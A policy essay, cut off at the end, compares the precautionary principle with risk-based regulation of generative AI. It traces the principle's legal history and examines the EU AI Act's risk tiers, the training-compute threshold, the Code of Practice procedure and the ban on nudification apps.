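# The precautionary approach to generative AI deployment, compared with risk-based regulation

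## What precaution and risk-based regulation mean

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with a possible danger before anyone can establish how real it is. In its basic form, it holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Strict versions require that protection and put the burden of proof on whoever creates the threat. In risk-based regulation, the regulator estimates the probability and severity of a harm, then sets duties in proportion to that estimate.

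Lawmakers developed both precaution and risk-based regulation for air pollution, chemicals, food and medicines, long before generative AI existed. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties by level of risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that the Act does not directly address the possibility of AI driving humanity extinct. They argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to address it, even though scientists disagree about the threat. Much of that argument depends on which of the principle's many versions one means.

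### Models, products and deployment

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. It uses a model, a very large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. Because engineers do not program a model's abilities line by line, they discover much of what it can do by testing it after training. Tests can't catch everything, so scientific uncertainty often comes up in arguments about release.

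A product, such as ChatGPT, is what people use. OpenAI makes ChatGPT by adding an interface, standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search to its GPT models. Other companies build products on the same models, so a homework tutor and a customer-service assistant may run on an identical model. Rules for products can vary with how the products are used, since a tutor for children needs different safeguards from a tool for programmers. But a flaw in the model can appear in all the products at once. The AI Act calls a model this versatile a general-purpose AI model.

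Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can deploy a model internally, for its own staff and research. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access through an app or a programming interface, so it can monitor for misuse and cut off users. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot shut down those copies.

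### From German clean-air law to the Commission's Communication

The term "precautionary principle" comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle"). *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, traces the principle to the German Clean Air Act of 1974. In the 1970s, German scientists and officials suspected that air pollution was causing *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but could not prove it. Sweden arguably adopted the idea earlier, without the name. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 allowed authorities to impose protective measures or a ban if a risk was not too remote, without having to show that harm would occur.

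*Precautionary principle*, published by Germany's federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), explains how precaution differs from ordinary safety law. The older duty to prevent dangers applies once damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution lets the state act earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and the polluter may then have to refute them. This can change both the standard of proof and the burden of proof, which people often confuse. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The burden of proof is the duty to supply it, so the party bearing it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A law can lower the standard without shifting the burden.

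German precaution also had limits. A 1985 report on the Clean Air Act combined early action with research, monitoring and a proportionality rule, which said that the cost of preventing a hazard should not be out of proportion to the likely benefit.

International documents have varied in how strictly they word the precautionary principle, with no steady trend over time. One of the strictest versions is also one of the oldest. In the World Charter for Nature of 1982, the UN General Assembly declared that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), an analysis for the European Parliament, compares two later declarations on the North Sea. In 1987, ministers accepted that protecting the sea "may require" controls on dangerous substances before there is absolutely clear evidence of a causal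 link. In 1990, they promised to act on persistent, toxic substances even with "no scientific evidence" to prove the link.

The most influential wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is milder than either the 1982 or the 1990 text. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, the principle rules out "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. It does not cover minor, repairable damage or measures that cost too much for what they achieve, and states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". A government can still justify waiting by citing expense or more pressing dangers, but not by citing scientific uncertainty alone.

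In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, and agreed on a much stricter version of the precautionary principle. Their statement, which had no legal force, appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It says that precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if some causal links "are not fully established scientifically". The threat no longer has to be serious or irreversible, and the measures no longer have to be cost-effective. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The participants distrusted risk assessment because they thought it gave new products the benefit of the doubt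 and left victims to prove afterwards what had hurt them.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made precaution a basis of European environmental policy without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a working guide for officials, set conditions for using the principle without quite defining it either. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect and then obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. The principle applies only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine, and even then, doing nothing may be the right response. Any measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. The Commission rejected zero risk as a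 goal. Critics cited by the OECD complain that it never set the minimum evidence needed to invoke the principle, and that it assumed regulators could easily undo a precautionary measure in light of new findings.

### Three versions and four parts

Bourguignon sorts the formulations into three strengths. Under the weak version, uncertainty does not justify delay. Under the middle version, uncertainty justifies action even where the link between cause and effect is not fully established, though most texts of this kind add that the action must be proportionate. The strict version prohibits or regulates an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. His analysis also places legal texts on a scale of scientific confidence, with Rio near the top and the 1990 North Sea declaration near the bottom. This placement is an interpretation, since the Rio text contains no percentages. Bourguignon warns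 that the three-way scheme leaves out how severe the harm would be and how much is at stake.

The OECD reports that one scholar counted at least 19 definitions of the precautionary principle. Nearly all of them can be broken into four parts: a threat, a state of knowledge about it, an action, and a command that permits or requires the action.

| Formulation | Threat | State of knowledge | Action | Permitted or required |
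|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Potential adverse effects | Not fully understood | Do not proceed | Required |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures | Permitted; uncertainty alone cannot excuse delay |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures, after a look at alternatives | Required; proponent bears the burden of proof |
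| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects beyond the chosen level of protection | Evaluated, but still insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion | A political decision; burden of proof shifts case by case |

The Wingspread statement is harder to classify than its usual label of strict precaution suggests. Its conveners did explain that those responsible for an activity must vouch "for its harmlessness", but the statement itself uses the word "measures", which could mean a warning label. Bourguignon reports that many authors think even the strictest reading of precaution prescribes no particular measure, such as a ban. That view broadly fits Wingspread but is hard to reconcile with the 1982 Charter, whose wording leaves no choice of measure.

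Lawyers disagree most about the fourth part. Read literally, Rio forbids using uncertainty as an excuse for delay but doesn't require any protective measure. Druzin and colleagues point to courts that have read more into it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to a state's general duty of diligence, so a state that ignored plausible indications of a risk would breach that duty. EU courts have also held that authorities must sometimes act on uncertain health threats. Reversing the burden of proof has won less support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help in interpreting a treaty, but not that it reversed the burden. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international support.

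Whether the precautionary principle applies to AI is unsettled. The Commission wrote mainly about the environment and human, animal and plant health, and European courts have since extended the principle to consumer safety. The OECD notes that its use beyond environmental policy remains contested. A principle based on health fairly clearly covers a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but applying it to a model that might spread political falsehoods would need further argument.

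European practice does not follow a single version of the precautionary principle. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* reviewed eight directives or regulations and seven court or Council decisions. Some laws required good evidence of potential harm and then relied on soft instruments such as codes of practice, while others imposed product bans on less evidence. The court and Council decisions were more consistent than the legislation.

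### Risk, uncertainty and the two errors

A risk is a possible harm whose probability can be estimated. Someone buying a ten-year-old car of a common make faces a risk, because they can look up how often its gearbox fails and weigh the cost of a repair against the discount. If the car is instead the first with a new type of engine, the buyer faces uncertainty, because they know just as well what a breakdown would mean but have no record to show how likely one is.

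The closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* adds a third state, ignorance, in which even the kind of harm is unknown. Its example is the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, which were once common in aerosols and refrigerators. Before 1974, nobody had thought to look for this damage.

These labels apply to outcomes, so one AI model can fall under several. A developer can measure how often a model gets arithmetic wrong. The chance that it gives a would-be terrorist decisive help is much harder to estimate, because the event is rare and depends on people the developer never meets. Druzin and colleagues observe that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it probable, but say that the risk is unclear and therefore cannot be ruled out.

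A regulator deciding under uncertainty can mistakenly restrict something safe (needless restriction) or allow something dangerous (missed harm). The European Environment Agency illustrates the choice with the London cholera outbreak of 1854, when the physician John Snow found that virtually all of 83 people who had died around Golden Square had drunk from the Broad Street pump. Most relevant scientists thought cholera travelled through the air, and the biological mechanism stayed unknown for another 30 years. Snow recommended removing the pump's handle anyway, and the authorities did so the next day. Removing it needlessly would have deprived the neighbourhood of a popular pump for a while, with cleaner piped water available nearby, whereas leaving a contaminated pump in use would have led to more deaths. That reasoning holds even though the removal probably saved fewer lives than legend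 has it, because the outbreak was already declining.

All 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's collection are of missed harms, from asbestos to overfishing. The editors also wanted examples of needless restriction and invited industry representatives to supply them, but found none robust enough to print. This is only limited evidence that needless restriction is rare, because the editors chose well-known hazards and because a safe product kept off the market never gets the chance to prove safe. Before a decision, however, the bias can run against precaution because, as the agency also notes, the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while those of inaction come later and fall on people who are harder to identify.

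Some arithmetic shows where uncertainty bites. Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth €10 million and might cause damage of €1 billion. If the damage has probability *p*, the expected loss is *p* × €1 billion, and holding the model back is the better choice once *p* exceeds 10 million ÷ 1 billion, or 1%. A regulator who knows that *p* is 0.1% should allow release, and one who knows that it is 5% should not. But if competent estimates run from 0.1% to 5% and nobody can say which is best, the formula gives no verdict. Weak precaution then tells the regulator that the spread is no ground for inaction. The middle version supports something proportionate, perhaps a limited release while researchers narrow the range. Under the strict version the model waits until the developer has brought the top of the range below the line, or, on the harshest reading, down to zero. (Money is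 a poor measure here in one respect, since no payment reverses an irreversible harm.)

The strictest reading of precaution is open to the objection that it forbids everything, including regulation. Weaker readings still require someone to decide how much evidence is enough. The European Environment Agency describes standards ranging from "reasonable grounds for concern", the European Commission's phrase, to the criminal law's "beyond reasonable doubt". It treats the choice among them as a political decision about who should bear the consequences of error.

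### Risk-based regulation, and precaution inside it

Because inspectors and money are limited, risk-based regulation aims to impose the heaviest duties where they prevent the most harm. This requires distinguishing hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of potential harm, while risk also includes how likely and how large the harm is, which depends on who is exposed to the hazard and how vulnerable they are. The same language model poses little risk when it drafts advertising slogans but more when it ranks job applicants.

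Risk assessment has four steps, which the European Commission lists in an annex to its Communication. Assessors identify the agent that may do harm, establish the nature and severity of the harm, estimate how much people or the environment will be exposed to the agent, and combine the results into a judgement of probability and severity. A regulator or legislature can then sort activities into classes and attach duties to each, as the AI Act does with its tiers. The duties are meant to be proportionate to the risk. A duty that is reasonable for a surgical robot would be excessive for a spam filter, and a regulator who imposed it on both would restrict the spam filter needlessly and have less time to look for missed harm.

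Risk-based regulation is only as reliable as its estimates of risk, and some of those estimates do not yet exist for a new technology. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to regulate an activity lightly or strictly until there is more evidence, and precaution is largely a view about which default to choose. If the rules stay light until someone demonstrates a serious risk, the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects harm, and regulators are more likely to miss real harms. Needless restriction becomes more likely if the rules are strict until the maker provides evidence of safety.

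The Commission reached much the same conclusion in 2000. It divided risk analysis into assessment, management and communication, and placed the precautionary principle under management, as something decision-makers use when the assessment is incomplete. It distinguished this from the caution that scientists build into the assessment itself, for instance when they set a safe daily dose well below the level their data suggest. In the Commission's view, proportionality, cost-benefit analysis and review apply to precautionary measures as they do to any other. The Wingspread group wanted to displace risk assessment and would not have accepted such a limited role for precaution.

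European law on medicines, pesticides and food additives already combines the two approaches. Legislators made a judgement of risk when they singled out these products as hazardous from the start. As the European Commission describes it, the law then treats a substance in these categories as dangerous until the company that wants to sell it has done the scientific work to show that it is safe. Most other consumer products don't need approval before sale, and consumers or public authorities generally have to demonstrate the danger.

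## How the EU AI Act regulates a generative model by risk

Suppose a company trains Larch, a large model that writes text and edits pictures, and sells access to it in the European Union. The company's duties under the AI Act depend partly on how capable the model itself is and partly on what people use the products built on it for, which the Act calls systems.

Both cases start from the same idea of risk. The official definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Legislators judged in advance which uses were dangerous and listed them, so for most products an official can find the right tier without estimating either quantity. To classify a product built on Larch, the official looks up its purpose.

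### Four tiers, sorted by use

The Commission depicts the Act's risk tiers as a pyramid. At the top, Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly for it in unrelated settings). High-risk systems are the next tier, and companies may sell them if they meet heavy requirements. Limited-risk systems, the third tier, carry transparency duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at a machine-made picture. Everything else is minimal risk, for which the Act adds almost nothing to existing law.

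Larch can fall into all four risk categories. The classifications below follow the Act's 2024 text, as reproduced in the *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The dates reflect the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains its text.

| Use of Larch | Tier | Main duties | Applies from |
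|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker in a text editor | Minimal risk | Nothing specific | – |
| Customer-service chatbot | Limited risk | Tell users it is a machine; mark its output as artificial | 2 August 2026 (marking: 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale) |
| Ranking job applicants | High risk, by listed use | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
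| Reading scans inside a medical device | High risk, by product type | As for hiring, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Companion that exploits a user's age or disability and is likely to cause significant harm | Prohibited | Do not sell or use | 2 February 2025 |

The chatbot's maker does not have to show that its answers are safe or accurate. A general chatbot normally stays in the limited-risk tier too, even if many people consult it about their medicines, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose for which its provider offers it.

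If a recruitment firm builds a tool on Larch that ranks job applicants, however, the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) covers it, regardless of the customer's size. The firm must manage risks throughout the tool's life and judge any remaining risk acceptable. It also checks its own compliance before selling the tool, because the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for hiring tools.

An employer might use the ordinary chatbot to rank applicants itself instead of going through the recruitment firm. Under Article 25, whoever converts a system to a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so the employer could become responsible for documentation about a model it did not build. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by handing over documents, describing known failure modes and giving technical access. This requirement does not apply if the provider has clearly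 specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in Larch's terms of service may be enough to do that.

None of the hiring duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months from the original date of 2 August 2026. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year. The legislators explained in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that compliance was a heavier burden than expected. They had already judged these uses dangerous when they listed them, but they accepted a longer period in which harm might be missed because firms did not yet have the standards they needed to comply.

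The delay also exempts some systems for longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. In principle, a vendor who launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to private employers without complying. But few generative products stay unchanged for long, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

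### A separate track for general-purpose models

Sorting by use does not work for Larch itself, because the model has no single use and can pass a dangerous ability on to every product built on it. The Act therefore places a second set of duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever others build with them.

The basic duties require the provider to document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

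The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard changes as the best models improve, and it is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

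Larch's maker must notify the Commission within two weeks after Larch crosses the threshold or the maker learns that it will. The maker may argue that Larch, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but if it cannot substantiate the argument, the heavier duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or number of users.

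This presumption is one of the more precautionary rules in the Act, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer before anyone has shown harm. However, a developer that fails to rebut it faces only additional assessment and can still sell the model.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough sign of its capability, not a measure of the probability or severity of harm. Capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk, since the number gives no information about who will use Larch or for what. The number is useful because a developer can work it out before training begins, whereas dangerous abilities may only show up in tests on the finished model. Its weakness is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

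In December 2026 the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that such a threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

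This is strong evidence against a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Anthropic had called a starting point when it backed SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. It is weaker evidence against the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the higher threshold but above the EU's, and the statement does not place any frontier model below 10^25. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, even though, as IT之家 reports, McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'.

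The statement also allows a wide range of values. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10^26. A commenter replies that the largest ones could still have used more.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may soon be out of date. If a given level of ability takes 5 × 10^25 operations today and better methods cut that to a third every year, it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 0.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, after two. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies can exceed 10^25 with ordinary models. A fixed threshold would then miss some harmful models and needlessly restrict some ordinary ones. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block, but it would have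 to do so repeatedly.

Other measures also have problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is closer to a measure of ability than a count of operations is. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. McCandlish wants regulators to look at a model's actual capabilities as well as the size of its training run. That requires tests. The EU's system works in roughly this way, using the operations count to determine who must run tests that are meant to reveal the danger.

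### The Code of Practice, from first test to release

The Act requires Larch's maker to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a procedure. The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its obligations. The Code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk.

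A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document that explains how it will assess risk and what safeguards it will need at each level of risk. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before release. It then completes the following steps for the model at least once before putting it on the market.

When identifying a model's systemic risks, the company must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could happen.

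To analyse the risks, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model, traces how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Its testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could. The drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also take part, unless the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The final estimate can be a number or a verbal score such as "moderate". A verbal score is realistic for a rare event like a biological attack, but it is harder for an outsider to challenge.

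To decide which risks are acceptable, the company defines tiers for each risk it must assess, based on capabilities it can measure, and includes at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that might fail. For example, suppose the company gives a model called Larch 100 hacking exercises and sets its boundaries at 20, 50 and 80 solved. Larch solves 45. If users got earlier models to score about ten points higher than testers did, a margin of ten puts Larch at 55, and the company must treat it as past the second boundary.

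A signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act first, if necessary by withholding or restricting the model, or by withdrawing or recalling a version already released.

The company can mitigate risks with measures such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. After adding safeguards to reduce an unacceptable risk, the company repeats the assessment.

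The company sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results, its safeguards, a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This justification resembles a safety case. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

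So before releasing a model, a company must have an approved framework, a completed assessment, working safeguards and, normally, a Model Report. It may submit the full report up to 15 working days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version containing its justification. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote, and does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, though the Office can intervene afterwards.

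This is close to strict precaution in form, because the model stays off the market until someone has justified releasing it. But a strict regulator would also set the standard of proof. In the hacking example, the Code doesn't specify whether the boundary should be 50 exercises or 70. The company chooses it, even though it profits from release. It must justify its choice to the AI Office, which can compare it with competitors' choices.

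### The "similarly safe" exemption

To avoid repeating the whole procedure for every minor model, signatories can skip parts of it for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A new model qualifies for a given risk if the company foresees no materially different way for harm to arise, the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and no known change in its design, abilities or safeguards could materially raise the risk. The company then needs no independent evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

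The reference model can be either one that has been through the full procedure or one that was on the market before the chapter appeared. In both cases the company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. For an older model, the absence of known problems can therefore replace a full assessment. This makes sense if people have used the model heavily for years, because their experience is evidence. It is less reassuring for rare harms, because one would expect even a slightly dangerous model to go two years without causing any. A company whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped.

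### Where the Code mentions precaution

In one of the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". This condition closely follows the one the Commission set in 2000.

In the Code, the precautionary principle is mostly a reason to look ahead. Under the recital, signatories should extrapolate from the pace of model adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. The recital does not make uncertainty count against release. Uncertainty instead affects the decision through the safety margin, a kind of caution that the Commission kept separate from the precautionary principle. Another recital commits signatories to proportionality.

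### A harm that was not on the list

A list of prohibited uses can only include harms that its writers foresaw and considered important enough to add. When the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, none of the prohibited practices in Article 5 specifically covered "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes. Such an app would mainly have faced the Act's transparency duties for AI-generated images. Its maker could have met those duties by labelling every picture as fake, which does little for the person in it. Other laws, including criminal law, could still apply.

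The legislators acknowledged in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that such systems were in widespread use by 2026. The Omnibus added prohibitions on realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and on child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, the date the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

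The new wording bans the sale of a system whose purpose is to produce the forbidden material. It also bans the sale of a system if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. Larch falls under this second ban if an ordinary user can get nudes of a neighbour out of its picture editor with a few well-chosen requests, even though its makers never wanted that. The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

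This second situation makes the ban fairly robust. It depends on whether misuse is foreseeable and how good the safeguards are, so legislators would not have to revise the text for a new editing technique or a new kind of product. But the ban covers only these two kinds of material, so the next unforeseen harm will need another amendment.

Such amendments are slow. The Commission can use a delegated act to add high-risk uses within the areas already listed, but a new prohibition requires full legislation. The nudification ban began to apply nearly 30 months after the Act was adopted. Even then, the Commission had only draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). Fines can already reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI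 Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

Samwald and colleagues had earlier included non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the examples that the Code's signatories should draw on in their more open-ended search for risks. But this would have stopped few of the apps, because the Code covers only models with systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a frontier model is not needed to undress someone in a photograph.

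The ban is hardly precautionary, since the legislators acted on a harm that was already common. A precautionary rule would have required safeguards once image models made the abuse plausible. However, a fixed list of banned practices lets companies know what is prohibited and limits officials' discretion over what people may create. The legislators accepted that even this ban interferes with freedom of expression, but defended it as closely tailored because it excludes cartoons, images made with consent, and medical uses. A general power to ban whatever officials found plausibly harmful would allow faster action, but it would be much harder to defend as closely tailored.

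### How risk-based is the Act?

Scholars disagree about what kind of law the Act is. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads it as reconciling precaution with proportionality, using the safety engineering rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, the prohibitions cover risks that are intolerable whatever the benefit. The high-risk duties cover risks that are tolerable once the operator has reduced them to the point where the burden of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The two lower tiers cover the remaining risks, which are broadly acceptable.

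That fits the high-risk tier well, because the provider has to reduce the risk and then judge whether what remains is acceptable. It fits the prohibitions less well. Scientific uncertainty had little to do with the ban on social scoring, although Teichmann describes the prohibitions as precaution in effect. The legislators would presumably have banned social scoring even if they had known exactly what its consequences would be, because they thought it incompatible with human dignity.

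Martin Ebers, a law professor, favours risk-based regulation, but in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) he argues that important provisions of the Act are not truly risk-based, partly because they rest on categories fixed in advance, with too little evidence and too little weighing of benefits. The example of Larch supports his argument. The hiring tool is high-risk whether a bakery uses it to fill one vacancy or a multinational uses it to fill thousands, although the multinational exposes far more people to it. The 10^25 threshold is likewise a count of operations, not an estimate of harm. Ebers thinks that guidelines, standards and delegated acts can fix much of this without a new law. The Omnibus gives this view some support, since it narrowed the definition of a safety component so that features offering only convenience no longer make a product high-risk,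 but it also shows that some fixes need legislation.

Other scholars see a shift from science towards constitutional values in how the Act treats risk. In chemicals law, a regulator can set a safe dose from toxicity data. Under the AI Act, a provider must also assess risks to privacy, equality and dignity, which have no comparable scale. Teichmann concedes that the Act contains no numerical threshold for acceptable bias and that setting one takes political and ethical judgement. The recitals to the nudification ban also appeal to dignity, autonomy and the rights of the child. "Risk" in the Act therefore often refers to how seriously a practice violates a right, with little weight given to probability.

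Rights-based critics object to making rights depend on risk tiers at all. The campaign group Access Now argued this in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published in 2021 before the Commission released its proposal. The group wanted anyone deploying AI to show first, through a compulsory impact assessment, that the system would not violate human rights. This is close to the reversed burden of proof in the Wingspread statement. Under the tiers, the Act gives much less protection to someone who suffers unfair treatment from a limited-risk chatbot than to someone who suffers it from a hiring tool, even if the injury is the same.

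Data-protection and anti-discrimination law apply whatever the tier, but they often rely on the injured person to notice the problem and complain, which is difficult when the decision came from a model that the person never saw. Requiring an impact assessment for every deployment would help, but the requirement would cover even a bakery's chatbot. The Omnibus has been moving in the opposite direction, with simpler paperwork for smaller companies and later dates for the high-risk duties.

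## When a precautionary duty is triggered

Under the AI Act, an official can usually tell which duties apply to a product from its use, and which apply to a model from the amount of computing used to train it. A precautionary rule provides no such criteria, so for each new threat someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and the possible harm serious enough, to act on. The threshold has to be low enough to allow action before there is proof, which is the purpose of precaution, but high enough that a rumour can't stop a release.

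### Plausible and serious

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle, under which people should take reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". Seriousness depends on how much harm the threat could do and whether that harm is reversible. Plausibility is a matter of scientific argument. A hypothesis is more plausible if it fits what scientists already know, explains what they observe, or resembles something that has happened before.

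Resnik separates plausibility from probability, and would count some threats as plausible even though he thinks they will almost certainly never happen. The claim that a chatbot could talk an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus has a mechanism behind it, because lack of laboratory know-how is one of the things that stops amateurs, and a model trained on scientific papers may be able to supply some. The claim that a chatbot could cause an earthquake has no mechanism, and imagining a bigger earthquake doesn't make it more worth acting on.

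How plausible a threat must be also depends on what the regulator proposes to do about it. The economist Alan Randall's rule is that evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R, where all three thresholds can be adjusted. He would accept weaker evidence and a less serious threat as grounds for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. On that view, a regulator could justify a monitored trial of a model with weaker evidence of a less serious threat than it would need to justify a ban.

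Even the principle's best-known critic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, accepts something similar for weak precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) suggests that weak evidence of harm might support only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might support telling the public, and still stronger evidence might support controls.

Druzin and colleagues hold that any risk of human extinction above zero is enough to trigger the duty they place on states. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many specialists take the threat seriously, but it carries limited weight on Resnik's test because expert opinion doesn't establish a mechanism for the harm. Given what is at stake, the standard is defensible as a trigger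 for some regulatory attention, but using it to trigger bans would prohibit almost every technology, since nearly all of them carry a risk above zero.

### One range of estimates, two decisions

Suppose a regulator must either release a model or hold it back, and the model is dangerous with probability *p*. Holding back a safe model causes a loss of D (needless restriction). Releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of H (missed harm). The right decision costs nothing in either case. Then:

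- expected loss from holding back = (1 − *p*) × D
- expected loss from releasing = *p* × H

Holding back is better when *p* × H is greater than (1 − *p*) × D, which rearranges to *p* > D/(D + H). (The earlier example in euros counted the lost benefits even if the model turned out to be dangerous, so its cut-off was slightly simpler.)

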